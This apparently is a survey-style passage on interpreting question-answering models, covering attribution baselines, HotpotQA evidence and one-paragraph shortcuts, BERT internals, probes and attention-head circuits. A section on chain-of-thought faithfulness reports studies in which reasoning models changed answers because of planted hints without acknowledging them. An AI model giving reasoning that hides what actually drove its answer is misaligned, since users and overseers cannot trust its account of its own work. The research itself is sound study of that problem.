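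*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) supports this approach. It found that erased or masked text often registered as unlike the normal input of an instruction-tuned Gemma model, while rewritten text did not. By this standard, phrases such as "in not many words" are better tests than one-word questions.

### The baseline as a choice

Integrated gradients also depend on an artificial input, called the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all zeros. They acknowledge that it corresponds to no real text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents no importance. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) calls the choice of baseline an open research question.

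The choice matters even for a linear model. These are the attributions for "gravity" in the three-feature example, first with a baseline of zeros and then with the feature values of "graupel" as the baseline:

| Feature | Zeros | "Graupel" |
|---|---|---|
| Question words found in the candidate's sentence | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Distance to the nearest question word | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| "Cause" with "under" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
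| Total | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Distance counts against "gravity" in the column that compares its score of 2.4 with 0, and in its favour in the column that compares it with "graupel", which it beat. Both are correct because the comparisons differ. Without a stated baseline, readers can't tell which comparison a heatmap shows.

Mathematical arguments for the method don't remove this choice. Sundararajan and colleagues presented integrated gradients as the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove four new versions, each for a particular set of conditions within a class of methods.

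Other reasonable conditions lead to other scores. If F is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller throughout. The Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can change, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

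### How words combine

In the product example, x₁ and x₂ each received an attribution of 1. The linear function G = x₁ + x₂/2 gives the same attributions at the same point, although it only adds the two terms. If x₁ returns to 0, G falls from 2 to 1, while the product falls to 0 because it is zero unless both inputs are nonzero.

The same ambiguity affects questions. "Super" and "Bowl" might each add some evidence, or the neural reader might use them only as a pair. Sundararajan and colleagues state that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

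Feng and colleagues scored the words in a question by leaving each one out in turn, then repeatedly deleted the lowest-scoring word and scored the rest again. When the question was which company won free advertisement due to a QuickBooks contest, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, even though the deletion had hardly affected the answer. A heatmap of word scores describes the network's behavior near one particular question, and may be a poor guide to the same question with one word fewer.

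An input word's influence is harder to trace when a language model writes out several steps before answering, because the word can affect the answer through the intermediate text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through those steps instead of assigning one row of scores to the input. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this method did better in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average, across a set of multi-step questions and a set of factual ones.

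### Recent evaluations of attribution methods

Researchers commonly evaluate attributions with two forms of the erasure test: sufficiency, which keeps only the highest-scoring words, and comprehensiveness, which removes them. Hase and colleagues compared integrated gradients, other methods and a search method of their own with a random search that tried many sets of words and kept the best. With equal computing budgets, only their own method consistently beat random search.

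Tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model can mislead. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the range of possible scores on a common deletion test differs between models, so a higher score for one model does not necessarily mean that its explanations are more faithful. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a related bias in tests that keep each word with a probability equal to the importance score the explanation gives it. A method that gives higher importance scores overall keeps more of the text and may do better on the test for that reason alone.

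They correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a suitable power. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.6, but their squares, 0.81 and 0.09, average 0.45, so the method can be compared fairly with another that averages 0.45. After this correction, their own gradient-based method did well on comprehensiveness for Llama and Mistral models, but no method was always best on sufficiency.

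*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions with the effects of changing 116 internal features of a language model. Integrated gradients scores correlated with the size of these effects, at 0.26 in one setting and 0.28 in another, but not significantly with their direction. The scores therefore gave some indication of which features mattered, but not of whether a feature pushed the output up or down. In the linear setting, the weights of a simple linear classifier did predict direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

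*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that existing explanation methods fail because gradients don't predict the effect of a large change to the input, while deletions create inputs the model wasn't trained on. It proposes training a model on masked text from the start, so that it learns to handle the deletions used to explain its answers.

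## HotpotQA: requiring the reader to name its evidence

Attribution and altered questions examine a reader after training, but a reader can also be trained to give reasons with its answers. In December 2018, Chen complained that researchers had mostly ignored interpretability and suggested two ways for readers to give reasons. The easier way is to select the text that supports the answer. The other is to generate a rationale that explains how the pieces of text lead to the answer. If the question were about the population of California's second largest city, the rationale would have to include that San Diego, with 1.3 million people, comes after Los Angeles, with 3.7 million. Chen considered this "far beyond the scope of current models". HotpotQA, a dataset with marked evidence suited to the easier method, had come out three months earlier.

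### Questions written about two paragraphs

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected the 112,779 questions in *HotpotQA* by showing workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles. For most questions, one paragraph linked to the other article, and the worker wrote a "bridge" question that connected them. For the rest, both articles came from a list of similar things, and the worker wrote a question comparing the two. The wording of a comparison can determine whether a reader needs both articles. The article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC is from the UK, but not whether the bands are from the same country.

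Workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer. One bridge question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The two paragraphs have eight sentences, and the worker marked five of them:

1. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone introduces the band (sentence 4), names Andrew Wood as its frontman (6) and reports that Wood died days before the planned release of its first album, "Apple" (7).
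2. The paragraph on another album, *Return to Olympus*, mentions that its band's lead singer was Andrew Wood, "later of Mother Love Bone" (2).
3. The same paragraph names that band as Malfunkshun (1).

In the standard version of the task, the reader receives these two paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, which are other Wikipedia paragraphs that share words with the question. In a harder version, the reader has to search all of Wikipedia.

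The joint score multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the evidence, does the same for recall, and combines the two products into an F1:

P = P(answer) × P(evidence)

R = R(answer) × R(evidence)

joint F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a reader answers "Malfunkshun" and names sentences 2, 4, 6 and 7 as evidence. The answer's precision and recall are both 1. The four sentences are among the five correct ones, so the evidence has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8. Joint F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.89. The score is high even though the sentence the reader left out is the only one that contains the answer.

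Yang and colleagues' baseline combines attention in both directions between question and passage, as in BiDAF, with attention from each passage word to the rest of the text. A linear classifier uses the vectors at the first and last word of each sentence to compute the probability that the sentence is needed as evidence. The human scores come from a sample of 1,000 questions.

| | Answer F1 | Joint exact match (%) | Joint F1 |
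|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, ten paragraphs | 59.0 | 12.0 | 41.4 |
| Baseline, all of Wikipedia | 34.4 | 2.6 | 17.9 |
| People | 91.4 | 52.3 | 82.6 |

Workers matched another worker's answer and evidence exactly on only about half of the questions. Yang and colleagues found that workers agreed less on the evidence than on the answers, probably because choosing evidence is more subjective.

### Two outputs learned side by side

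The baseline is trained to minimize the sum of an answer loss and an evidence loss. The two outputs share lower layers, and learning to find evidence raised answer F1 on the development set slightly, from 56.2 to 58.3. But this training doesn't require the answer to come from the named sentences. A network could achieve a low loss on both by finding the answer from its type and the evidence from word overlap. In ProRead, by contrast, the rules had to follow the query path to reach the answer.

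Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, tested how closely the answer and the evidence were connected in a later reader of the same kind. They removed up to four of the sentences it had selected as evidence and checked whether its answer changed, then did the same with sentences it had not selected. They also built a reader that selects its evidence first and sets the vectors of all other sentences to zero before looking for the answer.

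| | Usual reader | Reader limited to its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 63.8 | 60.0 |
| Answers that changed without the named sentences (%) | 77.1 | 86.1 |
| Answers that changed without other sentences (%) | 16.4 | 13.9 |
| Answers located outside the named sentences (%) | 11.6 | 1.5 |

The named sentences clearly mattered more than the others. Still, the usual reader gave the same answer to 23% of the questions without them, and more than one answer in ten came from a sentence it had not named. The limited reader does better on both measures, but its F1 is almost 4 points lower. Even this design doesn't guarantee that the answer depends only on the evidence. Its recurrent and attention layers process the whole text before it sets the vectors for the unnamed sentences to zero, so the remaining vectors may carry information from those sentences.

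Schuff and colleagues also asked 40 people to judge whether answers were correct, using the evidence each system gave. They accepted fewer wrong answers from the limited reader than from the usual one, although the limited reader had a lower F1.

The 77% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the sentence that contains "Malfunkshun" forces a reader to change its answer, however it found the name. The test therefore doesn't show whether the reader used the other paragraph, on Mother Love Bone.

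### One paragraph is often enough

A reader may not need that paragraph. The paragraph on *Return to Olympus* mentions a singer who was "later of Mother Love Bone" and had died, and it names his earlier band. If no distractor describes a similar singer, a reader can answer without any information about "Apple".

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a reader that runs the pretrained network BERT on each of the ten paragraphs separately, so it cannot combine them. For each paragraph, it produces a possible answer and a score for the paragraph having no answer, then returns the answer from the paragraph where that score is lowest. Its F1 was 67.1 on the development set. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time, which could combine paragraphs, scored 69.8 on the test set. Another leaderboard system that used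 BERT and could combine paragraphs scored 68.5, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the small gap.

One question asks for the former name of the animal that a reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. A person would first find out that the animal is the bonobo and then look up its old name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question describes an animal, so a reader can go straight to that paragraph without first working out which animal the reserve protects.

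Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students. With all ten paragraphs, the students' F1 was 87.4. Another group, who received the paragraph with the answer but not the other one the question was written about, still scored 82.1. The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account:

| Category | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | 27 | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? |
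| Weak distractors | 35 | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? (Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held one.) |
| Redundant details | 26 | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? (It had only one founder.) |
| Asks for a single fact | 8 | When did a certain album come out? |
| Faulty or ambiguous | 4 | – |

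Yang and colleagues had estimated that only about 6% of the questions could be answered from one paragraph. They based this on the reasoning that a question seems to call for, while Min and colleagues asked whether the other paragraphs left any doubt about the answer. The two results are compatible, but only the second concerns what a reader has to do to answer the question.

Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. On those that clearly need two paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first, the single-paragraph reader scored 54.5 F1, close to chance.

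*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) estimates how much of a reader's score requires connecting the supporting paragraphs. The reader is run once without the first paragraph and once without the second, and the more confident answer is kept. If that answer is correct, the reader could have answered without connecting the two. XLNet, a pretrained network, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after subtracting what it could score this way. A much simpler recurrent network had about as many points left, so most of XLNet's advantage did not depend on connecting paragraphs. The method shows that a connection was unnecessary, but not whether XLNet made one when it had both paragraphs.

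A reader can correctly name both supporting paragraphs in HotpotQA without using one to find the other. XLNet was trained on inputs that each lacked one of the two paragraphs, and when its two selections were merged, it identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2.

### Better distractors and better questions

Stronger distractors might restore the need for both paragraphs. Min and colleagues tested this by using the eight paragraphs that their own reader scored as most likely to contain an answer. The reader's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 after retraining on distractors chosen in the same way. F1 after retraining was similar, at 58.4, when all the distractors had to describe the same type of thing as the original paragraphs, such as a person.

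Searching all of Wikipedia seemed more promising, because it contains many animals and many actresses. The single-paragraph reader's F1 was only 38.4 there, about 10 points below the best system, but much of this loss came from the search. With 500 retrieved paragraphs, the reader's F1 was 39.1, and adding the two correct paragraphs raised it to 53.1. A low score in this setting may mean only that the search missed a paragraph, for example because the question about the reserve never mentions bonobos.

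In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) also changed the questions, building each one from simpler questions such as "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?". Before joining two questions, they removed the name from the second and discarded the pair if a trained network could still answer it from ten paragraphs. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this test. They also took distractors from paragraphs that support other questions in the collection, and kept the training and test questions from sharing parts.

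With equal amounts of training data, a single-paragraph reader had an F1 of 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. It would have scored 59.2 on MuSiQue without the question filter, so much of the drop came from the choice of questions. The distractors mattered more for identifying the evidence. On HotpotQA, a network that received the ten paragraphs but no question still identified the supporting ones with an F1 of 67.6, so something about those paragraphs distinguished them regardless of the question. On MuSiQue, it scored 66.4 with distractors drawn from all of Wikipedia and 0 with the harder distractors.

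### Reasoning written before the answer

Current language models can write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, which Chen thought was out of reach in 2018. For the bonobo question, a model might write that the reserve protects bonobos and that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees. As with named evidence, the explanation can be correct even if the model found the answer in a different way.

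*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two paths from the prompt to the answer. In faithful reasoning, information passes through the written steps. With a shortcut, it goes directly to the answer, and the steps are a justification added separately. To tell which path was used, researchers have to change something and observe the effect.

*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, was very accurate on MuSiQue although its written steps matched the annotated ones much less often. This could mean that it took shortcuts or that it found other valid routes, and comparing its steps with the annotated ones is not enough to tell which. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) examined 120 correct HotpotQA answers from each of four methods, all with evidence that failed the official check. Depending on the method,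 between 14% and 28% had a complete alternative chain of evidence.

A more direct test adds a hint to the question. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and six kinds of hint. Among answers changed by a hint, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

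These rates are inexact because they depend on how one judges whether a text acknowledges a hint. Three automatic ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning, so it may leave out the hint along with most other details. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will often not learn about the hint.

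An earlier experiment, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found lower rates with other hints. When one kind of hint had switched DeepSeek-R1's answer, the model mentioned the hint in 59.4% of cases. For another kind, it never did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained to reason at length, mentioned hints in at most 6.7% of such cases. A model could also mention hints often because it comments on every hint, so the experiment measured what share of mentions came with a switched answer. For the hint R1 mentioned most often, the share was 63.0%.

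If a hint changed a model's answer but the model's explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete. Mentioning the hint shows much less, because the rest of the reasoning may still have had no effect on the answer. The hints also supply an answer, so the model has little need to work one out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but also that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

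Researchers can test this dependence by altering the reasoning. Young describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. A similar test on the bonobo question would replace "bonobo" with another animal in the written steps. If the model still answered "pygmy chimpanzee", it could have found the name without that step, as Min and colleagues' single-paragraph reader could.

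## BERT: one pretrained network in place of a purpose-built reader

HotpotQA had readers output the supporting sentences as well as the answer, so that people would have something to check. In *BERT*, released a month later in October, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented a reader with almost no parts designed for reading comprehension. They added two vectors to a network pretrained on unlabelled text, then trained it on SQuAD in about half an hour. At its best, BERT scored higher than people on SQuAD, but hardly any of its parts had a known purpose.

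### Pretraining on missing words

BERT is a transformer, a network that uses attention in place of LSTMs. It splits text into tokens and gives each one a vector. In every layer, several attention heads update these vectors. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. For token i, it then computes

αᵢⱼ = softmax over all j of qᵢ · kⱼ

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

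Every token has its own attention weights over the whole text. After the attention heads, a small network called an MLP block processes each token separately. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 110 million parameters, while BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each and 340 million parameters.

The main pretraining task is a kind of cloze question. Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens at random and trained BERT to restore them from the words on both sides. For example, BERT might have to restore "gravity" in "atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". The researchers replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged. The mask symbol never occurs in real questions, so leaving some chosen tokens unmasked made pretraining more like later use. In a second task, BERT had to tell whether one stretch of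 text followed another.

BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. A single pass through this text provides roughly half a billion tokens to predict, compared with about 87,000 training questions in SQuAD. The pretraining text probably included many of SQuAD's passages, though not the questions.

### A start vector and an end vector

For SQuAD, Devlin and colleagues joined the question and the passage into one sequence with a separator token between them. Each token's first vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the question or the passage. After the last layer, passage token i has the vector Tᵢ. The only new parts are a start vector S and an end vector E:

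P_start(i) = softmax over all i of S · Tᵢ

P_end(j) = softmax over all j of E · Tⱼ

score(i, j) = S · Tᵢ + E · Tⱼ, where j is not before i

In BERT-large, S and E have 1,024 numbers each, which adds 2,048 parameters to the pretrained model's 340 million. Training on SQuAD adjusts all of them.

The span with the highest score also has the highest product of start and end probabilities, because that product is exp(S · Tᵢ + E · Tⱼ) divided by two softmax sums that are the same for every span. BERT thus chooses its answer by the same rule as the DrQA reader, and could in principle also join the start of one candidate answer to the end of another.

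However, the DrQA reader's final formula includes a question vector q, while BERT's S and E are the same for every question. The question can therefore affect BERT's answer only by changing the passage vectors in earlier layers.

These are the results on the SQuAD 1.1 test set. The BERT systems were also trained on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, which raised F1 on the development set by at most 0.4 points.

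| System | Exact match (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF with ELMo vectors | – | 85.8 |
| One worker per question | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| nlnet, the top ensemble on the leaderboard | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| BERT-large | 85.1 | 91.8 |
| Seven BERT-large networks, combined | 87.4 | 93.2 |

BERT's lead over the best specialised ensemble was small, but no single network with so little task-specific design had matched such an ensemble before.

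On SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the passage, BERT-large scored an F1 of 83.1, compared with 89.5 for people. BERT treats "no answer" as a span that starts and ends at a marker token before the question. It returns a span from the passage only if that span scores higher than the marker by a set margin.

### Fewer labelled parts to remove

*A Survey on Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) divides the earlier readers into four layers. The first turns words into vectors, the second adds context, the third matches the passage with the question, and the last picks the answer. BERT has no separate question encoder or matching layer, because the same attention heads connect words within the passage and between the passage and the question. It also has no inputs for word match, part of speech or entity type.

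This limits what ablation can reveal. Chen, Fisch and colleagues could remove word match and soft alignment from the DrQA reader and learn that it needed at least one of them. BERT may well compute something similar, but no labelled part does it. A researcher can still remove a head or a layer, but then has to work out what it did. Devlin and colleagues mostly varied the training and size of BERT instead. These are F1 scores for BERT-base on the SQuAD development set:

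| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full pretraining | 88.5 |
| Without the task of recognising the next text | 87.9 |
| Also restricted to the words on the left | 77.8 |
| The same, with a new two-way LSTM on top | 84.9 |

Context from both sides of a word clearly matters. The table shows which kind of pretraining works, but not which words or relations BERT uses to answer a question.

### Two simple mistakes

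Chen examined wrong answers from an ensemble of seven BERT networks. One question was about the minimum number of members a board of trustees can have. The passage gives the limits as "at least three members and no more than nine members", but the ensemble answered "nine".

Another question is how many times the Panthers have been in the Super Bowl. According to the passage, they advanced to "their second Super Bowl appearance", while the Broncos became one of four teams with eight appearances. The ensemble answered "eight", which is the Broncos' count.

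Chen suspects that such models match text in very sophisticated ways but have trouble with how entities and events relate. The examples fit this view. A simple preference for nearby words doesn't explain them, because it would have done better in both cases: "least" stands right before "three", and "second" right before "Super Bowl". In the second case, the form of the answer may also have mattered, since "how many" calls for a number like "eight", not "second", but the answers alone aren't enough to tell.

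### Following the vectors through the layers

van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, looked inside BERT networks trained on SQuAD, HotpotQA and bAbI. They collected every token's vector after each layer and reduced the vectors to two dimensions, so that they could plot the tokens as points. One SQuAD question asks for a common punishment in the UK and Ireland, and the answer is "detention". The plots show four phases:

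1. In an early layer, words on the same topic lie together. School words form one group and countries another.
2. In the middle layers, words that the passage connects lie together, such as "detention", "schools" and the countries that use this punishment.
3. Later, the words of the question lie close to those of the sentence that contains the answer.
4. Near the end, "detention" lies apart from all the other words.

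When BERT confidently gave a wrong answer, the phases looked much the same but centred on the wrong words. In one case, the question's words lay close to those of an irrelevant sentence, and BERT took its answer, "lectures", from that sentence. When BERT's confidence was low, most tokens stayed in a single group.

The plots can therefore help people find the layer at which an answer went wrong. Reducing a vector of 768 or 1,024 numbers to two dimensions leaves out much of it, although van Aken and colleagues report that grouping the full vectors gave similar clusters. A cluster also shows only that vectors are similar, not that later layers used the similarity to find the answer.

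*Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used integrated gradients to work out each layer's role. It found that the first layers mainly connect the question with the passage, a step that van Aken and colleagues had placed in later layers. The two studies measure different things, since words can contribute to a layer's result well before their vectors become similar. Ramnath and colleagues also found that for "how many" questions, BERT's later layers focus on other numbers in the passage even when the final answer is right. A high score for "eight" in a late layer alone would therefore not explain the mistake about the Panthers.

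### Probes

Van Aken and colleagues also used probes. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a linguistic property from a model's internal vectors (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). If the probe succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain information about that property.

Van Aken and colleagues trained small neural networks as probes, separately for each layer. The type of a name became easy to predict first. Relations between entities, and whether two mentions refer to the same thing, became easy to predict only in later layers. The sentence that supports the answer was easiest to identify in the last layers. This is unsurprising on SQuAD, because the supporting sentence is the one that contains the answer, and the last layers have to mark the answer anyway.

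A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Suppose a reader's final vector for each word has two numbers, and the second is 1 for nouns and 0 for other words. A probe can identify nouns perfectly from the second number. But if the start vector is (3, 0) and the end vector is (2, 0), the second number is multiplied by zero in both scores, so changing it for every word would not change any answer.

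*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a language model uses a property, such as part of speech, by removing it from the model's vectors and measuring whether the model gets worse at predicting words. A probe's accuracy at predicting a property turned out to be a poor guide to whether the model used it. The paper also cites evidence that probes can sometimes beat chance even on noise.

Removing only one property from a vector is difficult because the property may be spread over many of the vector's numbers, which also hold other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original removal method with random removals. In two of three cases, the random removals reduced performance more, so the drop caused by the original method was not evidence that the property mattered. The two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE,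 passed this check.

One comparison by van Aken and colleagues suggests that BERT uses question types on SQuAD. From the fifth layer on, training on SQuAD made it easier to predict what type of answer a question needs, while training on bAbI, where the type matters less, made it harder. This is still a correlation, because they did not test the effect of removing that information.

### Attention heads that follow grammar

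Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested the 144 attention heads of BERT-base one by one, without training a probe. For each word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's prediction, then checked these predictions against sentences with hand-annotated grammar. As a baseline, they always picked the word at a fixed distance, such as the next one. The table gives the best head for each grammatical relation.

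| Relation | Best head (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and its determiner, such as "the" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and its direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Verb and its subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing with 65% accuracy, close to the 69% of a system with hand-written rules. Nobody had trained BERT on any of these relations, but pretraining on plain text had produced something like the grammatical links that feature-based systems got from a parser.

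Other heads are harder to interpret. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator tokens, which carry no content. In a text of 128 tokens with two separators, equal weights would give the pair only 1/64 of the attention. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to separators when its function doesn't apply to a word. In the head for direct objects, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Gradients support this explanation, because from the fifth layer on, changing the attention to separators hardly affected BERT's output. This is an example of the problem in the dispute over attention heatmaps, that a large weight can have almost no effect on the output.

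The study covers BERT after pretraining, before any training on questions. It doesn't establish whether BERT relies on the direct-object head when it answers a question about who defeated whom. Testing this would require changing what the head does and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Tracing an answer to ten heads

Researchers have since done this with larger language models. They look for a circuit, a small set of heads and MLP blocks that causes a certain behaviour. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* finds its circuits by patching, which replaces part of one run of a model with the same part of another:

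1. The model receives the question of where the Space Needle is, with a passage in which "New York" replaces "Seattle". It answers "New York", which must come from the passage and not from memory.
2. The same model also receives an unrelated text, for instance about Big Sur in California. "New York" is now very improbable.
3. The researchers repeat the first run but give one head the output it had in the second. They hold every other component at its original value, so that only the head's direct effect on the answer changes.
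4. The head's score is 1 minus the new probability of "New York", averaged over 1,000 questions.

Patching about ten heads together gave a score above 0.95 in Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, meaning that the average probability of the answer fell below 0.05. For answers from memory, a high score required patching more than 30 heads.

The circuit also mattered for questions the researchers had not used to find it. When they disabled it in Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell from 84% to 12% on NQ-Swap, a dataset of questions whose passages contain a substituted answer.

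To make models switch from memory to the passage, the researchers used passages with a dash in place of the answer. The models copied the dash for 92% of the questions when the researchers increased attention to it in the three most important attention layers, and for 68% when they disabled the main MLP blocks for memory, though a dash is an unusual answer.

Other experiments trace copying to a limited set of heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes a common test for "retrieval heads", which pick out the right words in a long text. A head counts as copying a word if its highest attention weight is on that word in the text when the model produces it. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) found 87 such heads in the model OLMo-2. Disabling them lowered the model's accuracy at finding a fact hidden in irrelevant text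 from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 other heads had no effect.

That is about as clear as such a result can be, but the task is narrow. The test selects heads for copying exact words, which is also what the task requires, so it can miss heads that connect a question with a differently worded passage.

### What directs the copying

The ten heads copy the answer, but something has to direct them to it. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* looked for the components that act on those heads and, in Llama-3-8B, found a set with a score of 0.71. The researchers could not use these components to locate evidence or steer the model, and left them for later work.

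He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, studied what else copying depends on. They gave Qwen3-8B very short texts, such as one saying that a friend is called Einstein, and asked for the friend's name. Two groups of layers in the second half of the network did nearly all the copying. But when they stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name, the model often failed to copy it, even though the answer position could still attend to it. Almost half the time, the model gave another name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell".

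With two of the five kinds of text, the model often gave a wrong name or none at all. Restoring the answer position's original attention to the name corrected almost all of these failures. The surrounding words helped direct attention to the name, though they mostly did not store it. A list of the heads that copy the name does not show how the surrounding words contribute.

Circuits explain less when the answer isn't a single phrase to copy. The circuits study used one head's attention to find the supporting text in HotpotQA. With Llama-3-8B, the F1 for finding that text was 0.59 on the simplest questions and 0.43 on those with the most steps. It was 0.14 on comparison questions answered only with "yes" or "no", and rose to 0.48 when the model also had to repeat supporting words from the passage.

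It is also unclear how specific a circuit is to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For most tasks, disabling the task's own circuit hurt performance more than disabling a random set of components. But compared with disabling other tasks' circuits, it hurt performance by only 0.7 percentage points more with one method of finding circuits, and by 5.4 points more with a second method.

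The two methods also produced different circuits for the same task, with an average overlap of 0.23. Overlap is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 40 components that share 15 would have this overlap (15/65). Under the first method, circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

These results don't refute the finding about the ten heads. None of the six tasks involved answering from a longer passage, and MLP blocks made up much of the circuits. The circuits for answering from the passage and from memory also had little in common. Still, Li and Subramani give a good reason to compare a circuit with circuits for other tasks, not only with random components. The fall from 84% to 12% on NQ-Swap shows that Llama-3-8B needs its circuit to answer from a passage, but the same heads may also serve other tasks.

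Larger models may spread question answering across more attention heads than Llama-3-8B does. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measured how a model's own earlier answer influences its next one. The ten most important heads accounted for the whole effect in the smallest models, but only 28% to 40% of it in models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. That effect is not the same as answering from a passage, and the circuits study did find heads that point to the answer in Llama-3-70B. All these methods require access to a model's internal values, so outside researchers cannot apply them to closed models such as Claude or those behind ChatGPT.
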